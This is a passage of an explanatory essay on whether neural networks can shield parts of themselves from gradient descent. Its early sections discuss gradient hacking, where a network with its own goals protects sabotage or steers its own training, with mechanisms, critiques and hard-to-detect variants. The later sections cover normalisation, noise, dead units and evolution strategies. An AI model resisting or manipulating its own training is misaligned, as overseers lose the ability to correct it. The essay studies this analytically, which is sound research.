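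Each piece here is idle only because the other is present, like an instruction that appears twice in a row. This redundancy reduces the updates, but the protection is fragile. If both strengths are 0.99, each derivative is 0.01, and both pieces weaken. At α = 0.01, the shortfall from full strength grows by 1 percent per step, so both pieces fall to half strength after about 390 steps. Lasting protection requires derivatives of exactly zero, which would take either flat responses like those in the earlier example or rounding.

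Even then, only the sabotage is protected from gradient descent. The network is getting those images wrong, so gradient descent still changes any other parameters that could correct the answer. It might, for example, reduce the weight given to whiskers and eyes and increase the weight given to the shape of the ears. The proposal's defender claimed that a sufficiently capable network with goals of its own might construct such a mechanism, and did not expect one to arise by chance during training. That claim is much harder to test than the behaviour of a formula.

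### Whether gradient hacking could arise at all

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that no part of a network can exempt itself from gradient descent so long as a differentiable path connects it to the loss. If a malign part interfered with another part to make the output worse, gradient descent would simultaneously alter the interfering part, the inputs it relies on, its connections to its target, the target's response to it, and the target's influence on the output.

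The essay also argues that a component cannot protect itself from gradient descent through trade-offs or threats. A genetic algorithm accepts any change that lowers the loss, so one component can get worse if another improves by more. Gradient descent always takes the steepest local direction. It keeps no record of earlier losses, so a component cannot trade a high loss now for a lower one later. Because the derivatives describe only tiny changes, a threatened disaster further away has no influence. Gradient descent would trigger the disaster and then remove whatever had caused it.

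Most of this agrees with the examples above, but the insensitivity to distant consequences that makes threats useless also leaves the doubled sabotage at full strength. Mismatched copies can cause trouble because actual steps are not infinitely small. Plain gradient descent keeps no record, but common variants do, because they average gradients over many steps.

Conjecture itself distinguishes between ideal and practical gradient descent. In practice, a malign component might last through an entire training run in a region where the loss is very flat, though better methods of adjusting for curvature would remove that protection. It might also survive behind operations that block derivatives. Or it might raise the loss on some examples in a batch and lower it on others, so that its own updates cancelled out, which the writer considers the hardest case to detect. The writer's confidence came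 partly from trying and failing to build small gradient hackers by hand, though the writer admits that this might only reflect a lack of ingenuity.

The essay's main assumption is that the network learns from independent examples that its own outputs do not affect. Critics reply that this assumption often fails. Developers train models on text that other models have written, and on the best of a model's own earlier attempts. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, its actions determine which examples it sees. In *Gradient hacking*, Richard Ngo gives the example of a system that knows of a highly rewarded action but never takes it. The system is never rewarded for that action, so training does not reinforce it. Conjecture accepts that influence over the data opens another route. The reply limits the scope of the essay's conclusion without refuting it, and it does not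 show that padding protects a network, since this route works by controlling which examples arise.

Other replies accept the assumption about data. One is that gradient hacking might depend on the same general abilities that make the network good at its task, so that removing one would damage the other. In a crude, artificial version, the network gets the number 2, which it needs for a calculation, by adding up the weights to be protected and dividing by a constant. Changing the sum would upset the calculation, but one weight could still rise while another fell by the same amount. Training might also replace the sum with an ordinary stored 2, particularly if it favours simpler networks, which would free the weights to change. A deeper connection, in which no separate part does the hacking, would be harder to undo. It is also hard to study, because a toy network has no general abilities to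 connect the hacking to.

Ngo takes a middle position. He doubts that a network could create new local optima, points where every small change makes the loss worse, because they are rare when there are so many parameters. Without such a point, gradient descent would eventually remove the network's decision to interfere with its training. But the network might still steer training for a while, and the effects could last after that decision is gone. At a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, a small push could decide which way training goes. If the decision to interfere came from robust, general reasoning, the parameters behind it might also change less than the ones it was meant to influence.

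*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, judges such methods quite hard to carry out. One obstacle is that a model may not have access to its own weights, and the report suggests giving a model that access to test what it can do. *Challenge: construct a gradient hacker* asks for either a network that reads all its own weights as input and hacks its gradient when trained with infinitely small steps, or a proof that no such network can exist. Either result would show whether such a network is possible under those conditions, but not whether ordinary training would produce one.

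There is little experimental evidence. One researcher trained a network to recognise handwritten digits but to mistake one digit for another, a 3 for an 8 or something similar, while keeping the gradients on those two digits at zero. The researcher hoped the error would survive further training on correct labels, but it did not. The researcher described the work from memory and had not tried very hard, so the result is weak evidence, but it fits the analysis of the doubled sabotage, in which a small departure from zero is enough to start the repair.

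According to a comment on *An ML paper on data stealing provides a construction for "gradient hacking"*, a network can be deliberately engineered to retain the first input it receives in later training, but the commenter saw no way for such a mechanism to develop gradually. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, from March 2026, describes convincing empirical evidence of gradient hacking as still lacking.

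### When parameters share one budget

*Gradient clipping*, a common addition to gradient descent, does make updates depend on what else is in the network. To keep a single large gradient from disrupting training, developers often limit the norm of the whole gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds a threshold, clipping scales every entry down by the same factor so that the norm equals the threshold. Large entries for some parameters can therefore shrink the updates to all the others.

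Suppose the threshold is 1 and the gradient for some core group of parameters has a norm of 1. The gradients of separate groups are at right angles, so their norms combine by Pythagoras's theorem.

| Norm for the other parameters | Norm for the whole network | Core norm after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 0.10 |

This resembles the dilution of crossover, in which extra code draws a limited number of cuts away from the active code. But as the first row shows, inert parameters have zero gradient and use none of the budget, however many there are. Only parameters with large gradients reduce the core's share, and the loss is currently very sensitive to those parameters. Training also changes them, usually in ways that shrink their gradients, so the protection tends to fade unless something keeps producing large errors.

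Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, removes most of the remaining protection. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's typical size. If clipping always cuts the core's gradient to 0.32 of its original size, both quantities shrink by the same factor, so the step is practically unchanged.

Irregular clipping can still have an effect. Suppose half the batches push a core parameter up with a gradient of size 1 and the other half push it down equally hard. Without clipping, the pushes cancel. If other parameters have large gradients only on the downward batches, and clipping cuts the downward push to 0.1, the average is an upward push of 0.45. Adam does not remove this imbalance. The core then learns less from some examples than from others, but this moves the parameter, which would otherwise have stayed roughly where it was.

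Conjecture points to a different weakness of clipping. If a component's weights are very large compared with the threshold, changing them appreciably takes many steps. With a threshold of 1 and a step size of 0.01, no weight can move by more than 0.01 per step, so a weight of 1,000 needs at least 10,000 steps to change by 10 percent. Adam has the same problem, since its steps are also limited to roughly the step size. But the delay comes from the size of the component's own weights, and surrounding the component with idle parameters would not lengthen it. The essay also observes that developers would easily notice constant clipping of the same parameters, because they can record which gradients the system clips.

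## Features of network training that do weaken updates

Ordinary training can make parts of a network harder to change, though not because idle parameters shield active ones from gradient descent. If a network normalises its signals, its weights can grow so large that each update barely changes their direction. Noise can move training towards parameter settings where small changes have little effect, and some units stop responding and receive no updates. Luke's question about inviable code, whether it arises because it protects something or as a by-product, also applies to each of these effects.

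### Weights that grow and slow down

Most modern networks normalise the signals that pass between their layers. Batch normalisation, for example, takes a unit's total input on each example in a batch, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling the weights w that lead into the unit doubles the total input, but it also doubles the standard deviation, so the result stays the same. The loss L then depends on the direction of w and not on its length:

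L(κw) = L(w) for every κ > 0

Differentiating L(κw) = L(w) with respect to κ at κ = 1 gives w · ∇L(w) = 0, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. Differentiating with respect to w gives κ∇L(κw) = ∇L(w), so doubling the length of w halves the gradient.

Let G be the size of the gradient when w has length 1. At length |w| the gradient has size G/|w|, and a step of size α moves w sideways by αG/|w|. Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova (2026), in *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules*, give the angle through which this turns w:

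tan(angle) = αG / |w|²

Under batch or weight normalization, doubling the length of a weight vector halves how far an update moves it sideways. The same sideways movement also turns a longer vector less, so the update turns the vector by only about a quarter of the original angle. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, called α/|w|² the effective learning rate, where α is the learning rate and |w| is the vector's length.

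A sideways step also makes w longer. By Pythagoras's theorem,

new |w|² = |w|² + α²G² / |w|²

The table follows a vector that starts at length 1, with α = 0.1 and G fixed at 1.

| Steps so far | Length | Turn in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.7° |
| about 750 | 2 | 1.4° |
| about 12,750 | 4 | 0.36° |
| about 500,000 | 10 | 0.06° |

In practice G varies but rarely falls to zero, because developers compute each gradient from a small random batch of examples, and gradients from different batches point in different directions.

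Weight decay counters the growth by multiplying w by 1 − αλ at every step, where λ is a small constant. The shrinkage is proportional to the length of w, while the sideways steps add less length as w grows, so the two eventually balance when |w|⁴ is about αG²/(2λ). From then on, w turns by about √(2αλ) radians per step. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) also gives this result. The angle doesn't depend on the gradient size G, so with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, every such vector ends up turning by about 0.26° per step.

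Long weights can therefore delay change but can't prevent it. Under these settings, a vector that starts at ten times its balanced length needs about 230,000 steps to come within 20 percent of the balanced length. That is about half of the original training run of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which took about 450,000 steps.

Early measurements agreed with the theory. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that the effective learning rate in the first layer of an image classifier fell tenfold over 50 passes through the data without weight decay, but stayed roughly constant within each stage of training with it. In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) measured how fast weights turned in ResNet-50 and in a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters. In layers where the length of the weights had no effect on the output, the turning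 rate settled at the predicted value.

Language models usually have some layers where the length of the weights matters, so the theory need not hold for them exactly. They are also usually trained with variants of Adam, for which the effective rate is α/|w| instead of α/|w|². Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether α/|w| still governs learning. They trained a 124-million-parameter model with weight decay, then trained it again without decay while adjusting α to keep the ratio the same at every step. The two loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average, less than the difference of 0.011 to 0.016 from changing only the random seed.

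The match depends on the design of the network. Liu and colleagues fixed some adjustable scaling factors, which brought the network closer to exact scale invariance. One would expect this to improve the match, but the average mismatch rose from 0.0052 to 0.0184. They compared only losses, so the experiment doesn't show that the same parts of the network were changing in both runs.

Weight decay does not always stop the slowdown either. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) reports that weights kept growing during language-model training despite decay, and that this growth lowered the effective learning rate. Graldi and colleagues had to account for the growth to predict which learning-rate schedule would work best in models of 124 and 720 million parameters.

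The evidence strongly suggests that weights grow as a by-product of their updates, not because length protects what they have learned. Kosson and colleagues derived the balance for updates that are pure noise, where there is nothing learned to protect, and real networks matched it. Under exact scale invariance, the gradient has no component along w, so plain gradient descent can't favour length itself. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) points out that updates from other optimisers can have such a component. One could therefore test for protection by looking for weights that grow faster than the size of their updates predicts, especially if they all support one behaviour that training would otherwise remove. Showing that long weights change slowly would not be enough, since both explanations predict it.

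Padding with inactive weights doesn't contribute to the slowdown. Suppose half the inputs to a batch-normalised unit are always zero. The weights on those inputs affect neither the unit's total input nor its standard deviation, so the gradients for the other weights are the same with or without them. The vector of active weights changes direction slowly only if its own norm is large.

### Noise and flat regions

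Random batches also jolt the parameters, and these jolts raise the loss more where its curvature is higher. If a jolt has variance s² and the loss has curvature h, the jolt raises the loss by hs²/2 on average. If two solutions have equal loss but curvatures of 1 and 100, jolts with a typical size of 0.1 raise the loss by 0.005 at the first and 0.5 at the second, so training is more likely to leave the second.

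Finite steps have a similar effect without any noise. As with the mismatched copies, gradient descent overshoots where the curvature of the loss exceeds 2/α, where α is the step size. At α = 0.05 the limit is 40, so training can settle at the flatter solution but not at the sharper one.

Dropout adds a different kind of noise by switching off random units at each step and scaling up the others. For example, several units might have to contribute a total of 2, with each switched off half the time and the contributions of the rest doubled.

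| Contributions | Variance of the total |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 and 0 | 2 |
| ⅔, ⅔ and ⅔ | 1.33 |

With a squared-error loss, the variance that dropout causes in the network's output is added to the expected loss. Spreading a computation across more units reduces this variance, but adding an idle unit does not. Dropout therefore favours networks that tolerate losing units over networks padded with idle ones.

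*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) describes how noise can also create idle units. If all the weights into and out of a unit are zero, and the unit returns 0 for an input of 0, every derivative for those weights is zero, so they don't change. Similarly, two identical units receive identical updates and remain identical.

Noise can draw training into such traps because the noise fades as the weights approach them. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the weight grows on average. But one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, and after 100 steps a typical weight has shrunk to about 0.5 percent of its starting value. A few very large values account for the growing average. In Chen and colleagues' one-dimensional analysis, a weight collapses to zero if its average growth rate μ is less than ζ²/2, where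 ζ is the noise strength. This can happen even if zero is a local maximum of the loss.

In tests for collapse, two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, had large groups of units with nearly identical weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct units, but batch size had no consistent effect. Networks trained at a high learning rate for longer before it was lowered ended up with fewer distinct units and did better on new images.

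More recent work has narrowed the claim. According to *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026), noise that is equally strong in several directions leading away from a trap can't hold training there without help from an average inward push or weight decay. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites a result that seems to conflict with a lasting effect of noise. Image classifiers and language models that began training with high noise and then switched to low noise reached the same solution as those trained with low noise throughout. Chen and colleagues trained repeatedly on small sets of images, which may partly explain the difference.

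Collapsed units do not seem to arise because they protect the network. Noise can produce them even when they raise the training loss, and removing a unit whose weights are all zero leaves every other gradient unchanged. Identical units, unlike zero-weight units, all contribute to the output. One could test whether their redundancy protects the network by merging each group into a single unit that computes the same thing, adjusting the step sizes so that its output would change at the same rate, and comparing how well the merged and original networks keep their performance under further noisy training.

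Flat solutions are a closer parallel to protective introns. Unlike genetic programming, network training has no competing copies, but a network can stay at a flat solution because changes to its weights that would dislodge it from a sharp one do little harm there. If the noise from random batches causes training to favor flat solutions, more noise should give flatter ones at the same step size and training loss. If finite steps are the cause, training on the whole dataset at every step, which removes that noise, should give equally flat solutions.

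The kind of noise also affects which solution training finds. *Learning the identity* (2026) cites an analysis of random errors in the training labels. Training found the flattest solution when the errors were equally strong in all directions, but could find a sharper one when they were uneven.

### What flatness measures

Flatness depends on both the function and how the network represents it. Suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and should output the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the loss is (uv − 1)². Both versions below give exactly the right output.

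| u | v | Curvature for u | Curvature for v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 200 |

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used rescalings of this kind to make networks arbitrarily sharp without changing what they compute. They concluded that most measures of flatness can't explain why some networks do better than others on new data.

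The objection is weaker here because training changes the function only through its parameters. At α = 0.1, gradient descent is stable near the first version and unstable near the second, although the two networks are equally good. Rescaling therefore does affect how well a network withstands updates, but it makes u less sensitive only by making v more sensitive.

The same applies to transformers, the standard design for language models, which multiply a query matrix and a key matrix to determine which words influence each other. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, points out that doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the model's output unchanged but alters the gradients. Unequal scales can therefore slow learning in one matrix while speeding it up in the other. Under plain gradient descent, the doubled matrix's gradient halves, so its relative change falls to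 a quarter of what it was, while the halved matrix's relative change quadruples.

Researchers still dispute whether flat solutions do better on new data. Two papers from 2025 describe the same large comparison from 2020 in opposite ways. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that measures of sharpness had the highest correlation with performance on new data, while *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) cites the comparison as finding little correlation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports cases in which the sharper networks did better on new data. Good performance on new data is therefore poor evidence that a network tolerates changes to its weights, so this tolerance has to be measured by changing the weights.

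### Units that stop responding

Many networks use rectified linear units, which return their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit max(0, x − 5) is dead, meaning it always outputs 0, if x always lies between 0 and 1. Its incoming weight and its bias of −5 receive no gradient because small changes to them leave the output at 0. Its outgoing weight receives no gradient because it is multiplied by that output.

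Saturation weakens updates to a unit's incoming weights but not to its outgoing weight. The function tanh levels off near 1 for large inputs, so at a total input of 5 its slope is only about 0.0002 and the incoming weights hardly change. The unit still outputs almost 1, so the outgoing weight receives a normal gradient, and training can adjust that weight to cancel the unit's effect on the network.

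Like any idle circuit, a dead unit preserves its own weights but not the active units around it. It also has no current behaviour to preserve. If earlier layers change so that x reaches 6, the unit becomes active again with the weights it had before, so it could in principle store something from an earlier stage of training. The storage is imperfect because weight decay shrinks the weights of dormant units unopposed, as *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) notes. With αλ = 0.00001, the incoming weight falls from 1 to 0.37 in 100,000 steps. Developers usually exempt constants such as the −5 from decay, so the unit would then need an x of almost 14 to respond.

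Researchers mostly study dormant units as a possible cause of lost *plasticity*, the ability to learn from new data. In *Load Balancing Neurons*, half the units were dormant after a network had learned a series of image-classification tasks. With a method designed to reset dormant units, the share was 62 percent. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that dormant units became more common late in the training of large dense networks, while gradients collapsed. Large networks with many connections removed mostly avoided the problem. If spare connections protected a network's ability to learn, one would expect the opposite.

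The number of dead units is an unreliable measure of lost plasticity, though, according to evidence cited in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026). *SingularClip* (2026) lists the falling effective learning rate of normalised weights as a separate cause of the loss.

Some units are dead before training begins, so their deaths can't be a way of preserving anything the network learned. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* reports that subtracting the average from the inputs prevented most of these early deaths. Later deaths can also accumulate by accident, because a dead unit tends to stay dead. If each active unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at every step and none recover, about 63 percent will be dead after 10,000 steps, even if their deaths don't benefit the network.

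Some units that die later in training may preserve earlier skills, and this is harder to rule out. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that plasticity loss was a smaller problem when tasks changed gradually, but this could be true whether units die by accident or store old skills. Abrupt changes cause larger updates, which could kill more units by accident or make it more useful to store old skills in them. A better test would train a network on one task and then another, copy it, clear the dormant units' weights in the copy, and retrain both networks on the first task. If the dormant units had stored useful skills, the copy should relearn more slowly. If they were only a by-product, clearing them should make no difference or speed up learning by freeing them for new use.

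### Selection among copies

Ordinary gradient descent trains one network, but some methods train several at once. In population-based training, each network learns by gradient descent, and the system periodically replaces the weakest networks with copies of the strongest and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate.

The copies are exact, and gradient descent still updates each parameter separately, so idle weights don't reduce any damage. But tolerating a higher learning rate can help a network. Suppose one network's steepest curvature is 18 and another's is 10. Both learn stably at a learning rate of α = 0.1, where the limit on curvature is 20. If the system raises α to 0.12, the limit falls to 16.7. Training then becomes unstable for the first network but not for the second, which is more likely to be copied as a result.

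*Evolution strategies* resemble genetic programming more closely. They make many copies of a parent network, add independent random noise to every weight in each copy and score the results. The simplest versions keep the best copy. The noise raises the loss by roughly the sum of hs²/2 over all the weights, where h is the curvature for each weight and s is the typical size of the noise. An idle weight has h = 0, so it adds nothing to the sum, but it doesn't reduce the noise on any other weight.

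Padding therefore doesn't help here, just as it didn't under Stevenson's per-instruction mutation. It would help only if the system changed a fixed number of weights or scaled the noise to a fixed total size. Tolerance helps, as in survival of the flattest, because halving every h halves the loss.

Networks in such populations usually have a fixed size, so idle weights can become more common only if active ones become rarer, and having fewer active weights does reduce the damage. A rising share of idle weights would therefore not show that padding helps. To test that, an experimenter would have to add idle weights without changing the active ones.

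*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used evolution strategies to adjust all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters. This version averages the noise added to the parent to make each offspring, weighted by how well that offspring scored relative to the others. It then moves the parent in the resulting direction and discards all the offspring.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve Sudoku and arithmetic puzzles. Each generation had 30 offspring, made by adding noise of typical size 0.001 to every weight of the parent. Partway through training, nearly all the offspring scored worse than their parent, but the parent kept improving. Noise of any kind lowered the score, but noise that pointed in a good direction lowered it less, so comparing the offspring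 was still informative. Smaller noise produced more offspring that beat the parent but slowed overall progress. Moving the parent a small distance towards the best of the 30 also worked, but not as well as using the weighted average.

In the simplified model that Dailey and colleagues analyse, a parent with d weights and N offspring moves by α on average along the gradient and by about α√((d − 1)/N) in random directions. The movement along the gradient doesn't depend on d, so idle weights leave it unchanged. With their step size of 0.0005, the random movement is about 0.0001 per weight in each generation. Idle weights move randomly too, and would drift by about 0.002 over 500 generations. The weights of a dead unit therefore change slowly, even if plain gradient descent would leave them unchanged.

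Earlier research on evolution strategies, which Dailey and colleagues cite, concluded that the method naturally favours robust networks. One reason to expect this is that the method scores noisy copies of a parent network, so it favours parents whose copies still work. The puzzle experiments do not clearly show this robustness. Noise hardly changed the original model's average score, but after 500 generations, noise of the size used in training consistently lowered the score. The trained model was also much better at the puzzles, so its score had further to fall. A fairer test would train a second model to the same score by gradient descent and add the same noise to both. If selection among noisy copies produces tolerance, the score of the model trained by evolution strategies should fall less, and the difference should depend on how much noise was used in its training.
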